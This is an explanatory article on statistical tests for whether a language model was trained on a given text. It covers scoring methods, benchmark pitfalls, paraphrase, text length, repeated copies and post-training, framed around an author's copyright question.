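# Testing whether a language model was trained on a long or paraphrased text, and what the result means for copyright

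## What a membership test measures and how to set up a fair comparison

A membership inference attack is a statistical test for whether a given text was in a machine learning model's training data. The name comes from privacy research, where researchers worried that an outsider might discover, for instance, that a certain patient's record was in a medical dataset. Researchers now run the same kind of test on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers rarely disclose what they trained these models on, and authors and publishers want to find out.

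Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained its model on her latest book. She has the text and may have some access to the model, but she cannot see the training data. She can measure how well the model predicts her sentences and compare that with how well it predicts similar books that were not in the training data. She needs the comparison because a model also predicts a lot of text that it was not trained on. Her book is called a member if the training data contained it, and a non-member otherwise.

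A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens that really came next in the training data. To score a text, the tester feeds it to the model, notes at each position the probability of the actual token, takes the logarithms and averages them. The result is the log-likelihood per token. Written out, and in agreement with *PDR* (2026), a paper on detecting pretraining data, it is

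$$LL(x) = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T}{T}$$

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability that the model gave the token at position t. The fuller notation p(x_t | x_{<t}) means the same thing: the probability of the token x_t given x_{<t}, which is everything before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The number is never above zero, and the closer it comes to zero, the less the text surprised the model. In an invented example, five tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 have logarithms of −0.11, −0.69, −0.69, −1.61 and −4.61, which average −1.54. The one improbable token supplies about 60% of the total.

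How strong a trace a text leaves depends on the stage of training in which it was used. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, now covers trillions of tokens and may use a document only once. Fine-tuning is later training on a small set of texts, often repeated many times, and those texts are much easier to detect. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested a family of models that differ in how many times training ran over the same data, and found that detection improved steadily with the number of passes. OpenAI ran GPT-2 (2019) over its training data about twelve times, but the average trace was still faint. Its loss (the log-likelihood per token with its sign reversed) was only about 10% lower on training documents than on documents it wasn't trained on, according to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) in *Extracting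 Training Data from Large Language Models*. The novelist's book, if it was in the data at all, was most likely used in pretraining, so she is looking for a small effect.

### The scores and the access they need

The simplest test, called the loss score, uses the log-likelihood per token without adjustment. Formulaic prose scores high whether or not it was in the training data, while an unusual novel may score low even if it was. The other common scores are meant to correct for this.

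One correction uses zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, which packs repetitive text into fewer bits. The zlib ratio is

$$\text{zlib ratio}(x) = \frac{LL(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

where zlib(x) is the number of bits after compression. Conventions vary. Duan and colleagues divide the loss by the compressed size, while *Ethicist* (2023), a paper on extracting training data, puts the compressed size over the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so values from two papers are not interchangeable. The compressed size also grows with the length of the text and the log-likelihood per token does not. A longer text therefore drifts towards zero, and so looks more like a member, simply because it is longer. Anyone using this score should compare texts of equal length.

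Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues also compared the tested model with a second language model, and from this comes the reference ratio:

$$R(x) = LL_{\text{tested}}(x) - LL_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

The difference is called a reference ratio because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. If the novelist's book scores −1.54 under the tested model and −1.80 under the reference model (invented figures again), the reference ratio is 0.26 nats per token in favour of membership. The reference model must not have been trained on the book, or the gain cancels out. This is hard to guarantee because developers collect much of the same web text. Duan and colleagues tried a range of reference models, found that most gave poor results, and called the choice "challenging and largely empirical".

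Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no second model. Their Min-K% discards the easy tokens and averages the logarithms of the k% that the model found least probable:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{t \in S_k}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here S_k is the set of positions with the lowest probabilities. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text probably contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a member contains fewer of them. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20, which later papers have kept. In the five-token example, k = 20 leaves only the last token, and the score is −4.61. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the method tends to mistake an unseen text made of common words for training data.

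Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, judges each token against the alternatives that the model had at that position:

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, each weighted by the token's probability. The final score averages the lowest k% of the z_t values. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, the actual next token has probability 0.2, and the other nine split the rest equally. The actual token is then the most probable, and z is 2.0. If it still has probability 0.2, but another token has 0.7 and the other eight split the remaining 0.1 equally, z falls to about −0.5. Min-K% gives the token the same score in both cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first case is better evidence of training, because the token is at the peak of the distribution.

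| Score | What the tester needs from the tested model | What else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (log-likelihood per token) | The probability of each token of the text | Nothing |
| Zlib ratio | The probability of each token of the text | The zlib program |
| Min-K% | The probability of each token of the text | A value for k |
| Min-K%++ | The probability of every token in the vocabulary, at each position | A value for k |
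| Reference ratio | The probability of each token of the text | The same from a reference model |
| SaMIA and CDD | Generated text only | The true continuation of a passage |

SaMIA and CDD, in the last row, are for testers who can see only the model's output. The tester gives the model the start of a passage and collects several continuations. SaMIA measures how close these are in meaning to the real continuation, and CDD uses a form of edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another.

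None of these scores requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, although a tester who has downloaded the weights can compute all of them. Closed models are harder to test because their developers may return only a few token probabilities or none, and Min-K%++ requires probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Terms for these levels of access also vary between papers. Shi and colleagues call access to token probabilities "black-box", whereas Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, reserve that term for access to output alone and call access to token probabilities "gray-box".

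### From a score to a verdict

To turn scores into verdicts, the tester picks a threshold and flags everything above it. The usual summary of a test's performance, the AUC, doesn't depend on that choice. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A test can look good by this measure and still be useless in practice. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the loss score on an image classifier and found that it was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. It was good at recognising images that were not in the training data, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time.

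They proposed reporting the share of members that a test catches while wrongly flagging very few non-members. One such figure is the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. The tester sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of non-members, then measures the share of members that score above it. Random guessing would catch 1% of members.

This figure does not change with prevalence, the share of members among all the texts under test, which makes it a good way to compare methods. However, the chance that a flagged text is a member rises steeply with prevalence. In a hypothetical example, a tester has 10,000 texts, of which 500 (5%) are members, and a test that catches 20% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The test flags 100 members and 95 of the 9,500 non-members, so only about half (51%) of the flagged texts are members. At 50% prevalence, the same test would flag 1,000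 members and 50 non-members, and 95% of its flags would be right.

In general, with prevalence p, true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot TPR}{p \cdot TPR + (1-p)\cdot FPR}$$

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) use this formula to judge attacks on classifiers. They require a precision of at least 95% at a prevalence of 10%, which they consider generous to the attacker. To meet that standard, a test that catches 20% of members must flag no more than about one non-member in 850. Prevalence is rarely known in a real dispute. If the novelist's book was in a collection that the developer admits to using, a flag adds a little to an already strong case. A flag on a random self-published title should not convince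 anyone by itself.

Chen, Han and Miyao chose the best threshold for each of several subject areas and model sizes and found that it varied between them, sometimes even between samples from the same area. The novelist therefore cannot reuse a threshold from a published paper. She has to set one using non-members that resemble her book, and most tests have gone wrong in choosing those non-members.

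### Dates, topics and the blind classifier

In a classical experiment, the researcher trains a model on a random half of a dataset and keeps the other half as non-members. Pretraining is too expensive for that, so Shi and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiMIA, that sorts texts by date instead. Its members are 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which are old enough to be in most models' training data. Its non-members are 394 articles about events from 2023 onwards, which cannot be in the training data of any model from before that year. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 across five models on WikiMIA, compared with 0.67 for the loss score. Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on excerpts from novels and other books, again using books from 2023 as non-members, and reported an AUC of 0.88. With a threshold from that comparison, they flagged more than half of the excerpts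 in nearly 90% of a sample of 100 copyrighted books. WikiMIA became a standard benchmark, and at least ten new methods followed within about a year, most of them with high scores on it or on datasets of similar design.

Duan and colleagues repeated the exercise without the gap in dates. They used Pythia, a family of open models, and the Pile, the public dataset its developers trained it on. The Pile has a training part and a held-out test part, so members and non-members come from the same sources and the same years. On Wikipedia text, with the largest model, the loss score had an AUC of 0.516 and the reference ratio 0.579. No method reached 0.6 on any subject area except computer code. They then kept the same model and members but replaced the non-members with Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards. The AUC rose to 0.680 for the loss score and 0.796 for the reference ratio. The whole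 improvement came from the choice of non-members, since nothing else had changed.

In June 2024 two groups extended this argument by leaving the model out. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that read only the texts and never query a model. Such a classifier cannot detect any effect of training, so if it separates members from non-members, the two sets of texts must differ in some other way. Their classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets they tested, four of which appear here.

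| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Book excerpts (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The clues were often trivial. On WikiMIA, finding the latest date in each snippet and checking whether it fell before 2023 caught 52.3% of members at 5% false positives. Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books, had changed the file ending of a link in its prefaces from .htm to .html between the two collections. The scientific papers were only a month apart, but those from the later month were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a file name from a conference with a March deadline. Das and colleagues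 suspected that the book classifier might be picking up characters' names, so they repeated the test with no author appearing in both the training and test sets. The AUC fell to 0.803, still far above chance.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same result in their review, "SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)". Their classifier, which only counts words, scored an AUC of 0.988 on WikiMIA excerpts of 32 tokens and 0.937 on the book excerpts. In the books, fragments such as "didn" and "wasn" helped it separate the two groups, which suggests a change in how the files format contractions. On random samples from the Pile's training and test parts, the same classifier scored about 0.5, the chance-level result expected from a random split. They then ran eleven attacks on a lightly cleaned version of those random samples, including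 several with claimed gains on WikiMIA, and every AUC fell between 0.47 and 0.54.

Shi and colleagues cut the WikiMIA articles to 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens, found that the AUC rose with length, and suggested that longer texts contain more of what the model has memorised. But a longer excerpt is also more likely to contain a date, a new name or some other mark of 2023, each of which lowers the score of a recent article regardless of training. Both explanations predict a rising AUC on WikiMIA, so this result does not show which explanation is right. Length may also help when the texts come from the same dataset. Chen and colleagues sampled from the Pile's training and test sets and found that accuracy generally rose with length, though the strength of the relation depended on the method. Later experiments have examined the question again on OLMo 2, a model with public training data.

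*Gap-K%* (2026) still uses WikiMIA as a main benchmark despite the criticism, now alongside MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. Readers who see a high AUC in a new paper or an expert's report should check which dataset produced it.

### Choosing non-members for a real book

The cleanest way to validate a method is on a model whose developers published a random split of their data, as with Pythia and the Pile. Both June 2024 papers recommend this. Even a random split needs care, because separate texts often share phrases. Duan and colleagues found that over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles also occur somewhere in the training data. Removing the non-members that overlap most with the training data makes the comparison worse. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers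 rose from 0.512 to 0.792. On the same filtered papers, the word-counting classifier of Meeus and colleagues could tell members from non-members with an AUC of 0.783 without using the language model at all.

Commercial models have no published split, so the novelist has to find her own non-members. Only books from after the model's training cutoff are certain non-members, but they are newer than hers, and books of the same age may be members themselves. Meeus and colleagues suggest using texts from as close to the cutoff as possible. When they compared scientific papers from the month before one model's cutoff with papers from the month after, the word-counting classifier's score fell to 0.534, and the attacks also fell to near chance. This approach requires a known cutoff and a steady supply of similar texts on either side of it. Newspapers can provide that supply, but Meeus and colleagues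 say crime novels may not.

The comparison books should match the suspected book in genre and, as nearly as the training cutoff allows, in year of publication. The excerpts should be the same length and come from files in the same format, with the front matter removed. Before anyone queries the model, a word-counting classifier should try to tell the suspected books from the comparison books, with no author in both its training and test sets. This requires a group of suspected books, since one title is too little to train on. If the classifier succeeds, a high membership score means little, because any membership test may be responding to the same difference. If it fails, the comparison has passed only a minimum check, since a more capable classifier might still find a difference that word counts miss.

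Well-known passages need separate treatment. A quotation that has spread through reviews and fan sites can be in the training data even if the book is not, so a test on a novel's most famous page partly measures how famous that page is. Some researchers go further and conclude that nobody can put a limit on the false-positive rate without a random choice made before training.

### Two different questions about paraphrase

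So far the tester and the model have had the same wording. When a paraphrase comes in, it matters who has it.

Sometimes a model was trained on the original text but the tester has only a paraphrase, as when a publisher has only a later, revised edition of a book. Shi and colleagues studied this case by having ChatGPT reword the WikiMIA texts. The AUC of Min-K% fell only from 0.67 to 0.66 on a small Pythia model and stayed at 0.74 on the largest LLaMA model. This is weak evidence that the test recognizes paraphrased training text, because the two groups of WikiMIA articles can be told apart by the dates of the events they cover, and rewording doesn't change those dates.

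Duan and colleagues, who used random splits, found the reverse. They replaced about 5% of the tokens in members with others of similar meaning, then applied a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of non-members. The loss score flagged only 2.5% of the altered scientific papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles, both below the 10% rate for non-members. The reference ratio flagged 4.0% and 8.2%. The loss score depends so heavily on exact wording that swapping a single token for a random one stopped it from flagging any of the altered texts.

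In the other situation, the model was trained on a paraphrase and the tester has the original. The novelist would be in this position if a developer had rewritten her book and trained on the rewritten version. Her own sentences would not be in the training data, so any trace of the book would have to come from what the paraphrase kept, such as names, the order of events and a few unchanged phrases. The experiments of Shi and of Duan do not show how strong that trace would be, because the models they tested were trained on the original wording.

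## How much of a document to score

Suppose the developer trained on the novelist's book in its original wording. The book may run to 130,000 tokens, and she has to decide how many to score. Scoring more text gives a steadier average, but in the most closely controlled experiment so far, nearly all the benefit came within the first 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words). Even then, the test identified only a few in every hundred of the documents the model had been trained on. Scoring more text reduces only one of the two sources of variation in a document's score.

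### Token noise and differences between documents

When a model trains on a text, the probabilities of some of the text's tokens rise a lot, most barely change and some fall, so the average change over a short passage depends heavily on the passage. This variation, called token noise, shrinks as more tokens are averaged. If the tokens were independent and each had a standard deviation of s, the average over T of them would have a standard deviation of s/√T, so halving the token noise would take four times as much text.

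Differences between documents do not shrink in this way. The tested model and the reference model always differ in more than whether they trained on one particular book. If the tested model also trained on more crime fiction, it will predict every crime novel a little better throughout, including those it never trained on. Scoring more of the book measures that advantage more precisely but does not remove it.

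Let m be the average amount by which training on a document raises its reference ratio, and let w be the standard deviation of the differences between documents. Now subtract the score of a random non-member from that of a random member. The result averages m, and its variance is 2(w² + s²/T), because each of the two documents brings its own noise. The AUC is the chance that the result is above zero. If the noise roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, that chance is

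$$AUC \approx \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\,(w^2 + s^2/T)}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. As T grows, s²/T vanishes and the AUC approaches Φ(m/(w√2)), a ceiling that no amount of text can lift.

With the invented values m = 0.02, w = 0.02 and s = 0.6, the AUC is 0.59 for 100 tokens, 0.69 for 900 and 0.75 for 10,000. Scoring 100,000 tokens instead of 10,000 adds less than 0.01, because the ceiling is 0.76. The two kinds of noise are equal at s²/w² tokens, here 900, where the number inside Φ is 71% of its maximum. It is 89% of its maximum at four times that length and 95% at ten times.

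Real tokens are not independent, since a model that predicts the first half of a name well will usually predict the second half well too. T should therefore be the effective number of tokens, meaning the number of independent tokens that would give an equally steady average. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) shows that a test accounting for the correlation between tokens detects much more memorisation than one that ignores it.

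Token noise also has a long tail. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 texts and compared it token by token with the original model. About 1.8% of the tokens in the fine-tuning texts lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, against 0.3% in a normal distribution. Many of these outliers were specialist terms that recur throughout the fine-tuning set. The model had learned to predict them in any text on the subject, so they are not evidence of membership, but a single one can dominate an average.

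Chen, Du and their co-authors slide windows of 2 to 40 tokens along the text and count the windows in which the fine-tuned model does better than the reference model, ignoring by how much. Across eleven datasets, this raised the average AUC from 0.754, for the best earlier method, to 0.839, and the share of training texts detected at a 1% false positive rate from 5.2% to 14.6%. They tested only fine-tuning and conjecture that a similar analysis would help with pretraining.

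### What the early length experiments found

Several groups had varied the length of the text before anyone tested the two-part model directly. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested a small language model trained on hospital notes, using held-out notes from the same collection as non-members. Between samples of 10 to 20 tokens and samples of 20 to 60, the AUC rose from 0.830 to 0.900 with a reference model and from 0.516 to 0.662 without one. Token noise probably dominated in samples this short, and the two-part model predicts the largest gain from longer text in that case.

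*Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaneko, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced SaMIA, the test that needs only generated text. In its original form, it gives the model the first half of a text and counts how many words of the real second half appear in ten generated continuations. As texts grew from 32 to 256 tokens, its AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on one model and from 0.53 to 0.71 on another. The loss score's AUC rose much less, for example from 0.64 to 0.68 on Pythia.

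All these texts came from WikiMIA, so the dates of the articles may explain some of the rise. The 256-token group had only 51 members and 31 non-members. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.80 from so few texts has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way.

Chen, Han and Miyao drew both groups from the same datasets to avoid relying on dates, and ran thousands of experiments on texts of up to 1,000 tokens. For each method they calculated the rank correlation between text length and AUC, which is 1 if AUC always rises with length and −1 if it always falls.

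| Method | Correlation of AUC with length, Pythia models | Correlation of AUC with length, OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K%++ | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Min-K% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Loss | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Reference ratio | 0.11 | not tested |
| CDD | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| SaMIA | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Min-K%++ gained the most from length. The correlation between its performance and text length ranged from 0.21 on one set of computer code to 0.81 on truncated court opinions. SaMIA did worse on longer texts, the opposite of what Kaneko and colleagues had reported. Chen, Han and Miyao used a version of SaMIA that compares meaning instead of counting words, and they suggest that over a long passage the generated text drifts away from the original whether or not the model was trained on that original.

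Most of the AUCs in these experiments lay between 0.50 and 0.52, so a method's results could correlate positively with length and still be close to guessing on the longer texts. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes a different kind of test, an attack that uses attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones), and reports that its performance fell steadily with length on every model tested.

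### A controlled re-run of a real training stage

None of these experiments could show what training on one document had changed, because nobody had the same model trained without that document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came very close to having such a model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. The institute pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens and then on 50 billion more in a stage called mid-training. During mid-training, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model, falls steadily to zero.

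A random seed, the number that starts a computer's shuffle, fixes the order of the training data, so other researchers can reproduce that order. Banaei and colleagues started from the released model as it stood before mid-training and repeated that stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with documents of their own. Their control was the institute's run with the same seed, which is close to an ideal reference model because it had the same training without those documents.

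Banaei and colleagues assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly papers from arXiv (an online archive of scientific papers), Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange (a group of question-and-answer sites). The two documents in a pair came from the same source and were similar in length and in how well the model predicted them before the training stage began. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data, so a blind classifier, which sees the text but not the model, should do no better than chance. They also searched the model's released training data for the documents that were supposed to be new, and replaced 156 candidates that shared a run of at least 40 words with it.

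The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which neither document had appeared in the training data before and the one chosen for training was included once. The other pairs tested repeated copies, edited Wikipedia pages, synthetic text, and a switch between the LaTeX and PDF versions of papers.

### What one exposure reveals about one document

Training on a document once raised its log-likelihood per token by 0.0221 nats more than that of its untrained partner, which is about a 2% greater rise in the probability of a typical token. The effect was tiny but consistent, with the trained document gaining more in 85.4% of pairs. The average difference was 40 standard deviations from what random coin flips would give, so chance could not plausibly explain it.

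An average measure such as AUC isn't enough for a tester with a single document. With the control as the reference model, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at 1% false positives and 0.19% at 0.1% false positives. If 5% of the documents under test are members, a document flagged at the 1% threshold is a member only 17% of the time. If half are members, that rises to 79%. Banaei and colleagues got far stronger results from sets of documents.

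No outside tester would have such a good reference, so they repeated the test with references that an outsider might obtain.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss score) | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| The released model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| A run of the same stage with the data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The control run | 0.767 | 3.8% |

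In the two-part model, a good reference lowers w. Training on a document adds about 0.022 nats per token whichever reference the tester uses, but without a reference the scores also vary with how predictable each document is. The AUC without a reference is 0.519, which implies that the difference in score between a random member and a random non-member has a spread of about 0.46, about fifteen times the spread with the reference. Scoring more tokens cannot fix this, because a book that is hard to predict is usually hard to predict throughout.

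The run with a different data order was nearly as good as the control, but it had exactly the right mixture of data. A tester who had to reconstruct that mixture from a published description would probably do worse. The novelist is unlikely to have any reference this close to a commercial model.

### How much of the error more text could remove

The published figures allow a check on the two-part model, using a normal approximation that Banaei and colleagues did not make themselves. The difference in gain between the two documents of a pair had a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309. That standard deviation already includes the noise of both documents, so it replaces the whole square root in the formula. Dividing 0.0221 by 0.0309 gives 0.715, and Φ(0.715) is 0.76, close to the measured 0.767.

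Banaei and colleagues estimated that token noise accounted for 17% of the variance. If every document were infinitely long, that noise would disappear, the standard deviation would fall to 0.0309 × √0.83 = 0.0282, and the AUC would rise to only about 0.78.

The approximation is crude. It implies that the trained document should have beaten its partner in 76% of pairs, but the actual figure was 85.4%. A single normal curve fits the pairs badly because they mix sources with narrow and wide spreads. Still, the error would have to be very large for length to be the main obstacle.

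Banaei and colleagues also tested length directly by scoring increasing amounts of each paper in the 1,616 pairs of arXiv papers where both had at least 4,096 tokens. The AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096. Scoring the rest of each paper added 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.008, so the true gain may be zero.

The approximation gives a curve of similar shape. In arXiv papers, which averaged about 8,700 tokens, token noise made up 9% of the variance. This implies the two kinds of noise are equal at roughly 860 tokens.

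| Tokens scored per paper | AUC from the approximation | AUC measured |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.587 |
| 512 | 0.65 | not reported for these pairs |
| 1,024 | 0.68 | not reported for these pairs |
| 4,096 | 0.72 | 0.726 |
| The whole paper | 0.73 | 0.729 |
| No limit | 0.74 | impossible to measure |

The approximation is too low for the first 16 tokens, perhaps because the opening of a paper contributes disproportionately to the effect. Banaei and colleagues cut a separate group of papers to fixed lengths, and the AUC rose from 0.61 at 512 tokens to 0.80 at 4,096. With only 50 pairs at each length, those figures could be off by 0.1 in either direction.

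### Why short posts were easier to detect than long papers

Short posts were easier to detect than papers, so length was not the most important factor. Each kind of document in this table has its own threshold, set from non-members of the same kind.

| Documents | Average length in tokens | Mean effect (nats per token) | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | about 800 | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
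| Wikipedia pages missing from the training data | about 1,300 | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Newly created Wikipedia pages | about 800 | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | about 8,700 | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |

Training raised the likelihood of StackExchange posts and arXiv papers by almost the same amount, but the spread was smaller for the posts. Under the normal approximation, an AUC of 0.962 implies a spread of about 0.014 for the posts, and an AUC of 0.718 implies about 0.040 for the papers. Posts have more token noise because they have fewer tokens to average, but they differ much less from one another in other respects. Banaei and colleagues describe them as short and often formulaic.

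Part of the spread among papers may come from the experiment itself. About 90% of the inserted tokens were from arXiv papers, and the model became better at predicting such papers in general. Papers it had never trained on gained 0.042 nats per token over the control, nearly twice the 0.023 gained from training on a particular paper. Wikipedia pages left out of training gained only 0.011. As a result, papers left out of training scored higher on average than Wikipedia pages included in it.

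This is why a separate threshold for each kind of document helps so much. With a single threshold, the arXiv non-members determined where it was set, and the test caught 3.8% of members. With separate thresholds, it caught 16.5% overall. Similarly, the novelist's crime novel may score highly on a model trained on a lot of crime fiction but not on her book, so her comparison books must also be crime novels.

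### Adjusting for each document's own token noise

A short document can get a high reference ratio by luck more easily than a long one. The standardized ratio corrects for this by dividing the reference ratio by its estimated token noise:

$$Z(x) = \frac{R(x)}{s_d / \sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the token-by-token differences between the two models within the document, and T_eff is the effective number of tokens. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the correlation between neighbouring tokens was modest, and T_eff was 74% of the token count for the median document.

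Against the control, the adjustment barely changed the AUC, from 0.767 to 0.778, but it raised the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, it raised the share from 16.5% to 31.4%. The share rose from 8.5% to 28.5% for newly created Wikipedia pages, but only from 5.5% to 12.5% for arXiv papers. The adjustment cannot help with differences between documents, which dominate in long texts. It also helped little when the reference was poor. With the model from before mid-training as the reference, the test still caught only 2.0% of members.

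Banaei and colleagues then measured how many individual documents a tester could identify as members while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5%. Half the documents in their pools were members. With the plain reference ratio and one threshold for all documents, a tester could identify none of the 4,832 members, compared with about 54 with the standardized ratio.

The standardized ratio is useful for ranking documents against matched non-members, but it should not be converted directly into a probability, even though it looks like a z-score. A z-score above 2.33 should occur by chance about once in a hundred times. In this experiment, 48% of the non-members scored above 2.33 because the inserted documents had also raised the likelihood of similar documents.

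### Repeated copies

In the formula, scoring more text reduces s²/T, and extra copies in the training data raise m. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times and found that the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies in the training data | Mean effect (nats per token) | Mean effect divided by its spread | Members caught at 1% false positives |
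|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% |

The effect grew nearly sevenfold between one copy and eight, while the spread only about doubled. With 32 copies, the test identified all 40 members. The detection rates are rough. There were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies from two to sixteen, so the threshold depended on the scores of one or two non-members.

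Even with eight copies, how often a flag is correct depends on the share of tested documents that are members. If 5% are members, 81% of flags are correct, but if only 0.2% are, 13% of flags are correct.

A successful novel may well appear in a training set more than once, in several pirated files or in chapters posted on different sites. If the developer did not remove the duplicates, the novelist has a much better chance of detecting that the model was trained on her book than the single-copy results suggest. But she cannot know how many copies there were, and she cannot assume a large number to explain a high score.

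### What later training does to the trace

The trace of a document fades as training continues. Banaei and colleagues scored the model at 24 points during mid-training and found that each document's likelihood rose sharply soon after its copy was inserted, then declined. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%.

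At the end of the stage, however, early and late documents were about equally detectable. The early ones had a larger effect at first, because the learning rate was higher then, but more of that effect had faded. This balance depends on how the learning rate fell in this run. A book used early in a pretraining run of trillions of tokens may have left a much fainter trace, or the higher learning rate may also have made up for the fading.

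Developers post-train most models before release so that they follow instructions and answer questions well. Banaei and colleagues applied the institute's full post-training recipe to both the tested model and the control. The recipe consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. At the stage corresponding to the released chat model, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, but the test caught 4.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, about the same as before.

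The average does not show how differently post-training affected short and long documents. After post-training, the AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while that for arXiv papers rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737, leaving short posts with almost no advantage. The high AUC for short texts is therefore unlikely to carry over to chat models. The reference model in this comparison had also been through identical post-training, which someone testing a commercial model could not arrange.

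### How far the OLMo 2 results apply

The experiment covers one small model and one training stage. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat the earlier 4-trillion-token pretraining, the stage in which most books in a commercial model's data would have been used. The setup also favoured the tester, because every inserted document began at the start of a training window, where the scoring also began, and the reference was better than any an outsider could obtain. They chose only the reference ratio before the experiment and added the standardized ratio, the separate thresholds and the post-training comparison later.

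Model size could push the results in the other direction. Chen, Han and Miyao found that Min-K%++ had an AUC above 0.55 in 11 settings with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and in 173 with the 12-billion-parameter one. The largest commercial models are much bigger, and nobody has repeated the OLMo 2 experiment at that scale.

Better reference models alone do not seem to solve the problem. Earlier researchers suspected that attacks on language models failed because they used too few reference models, since training many was too expensive. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports on attacks that did use many. They could succeed against pretrained language models, but their overall success was limited.

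### Choosing a length for a real book

The 4,096-token figure comes from arXiv papers and one model, so it may not hold for other texts or models. The novelist can estimate the right length for her own test from her comparison books. She scores an excerpt of the same length from each book under both models and keeps the token-by-token differences. From these she calculates each excerpt's token noise, s_d²/T_eff. She then subtracts the average token noise from the variance of the scores across all the comparison books to get an estimate of w².

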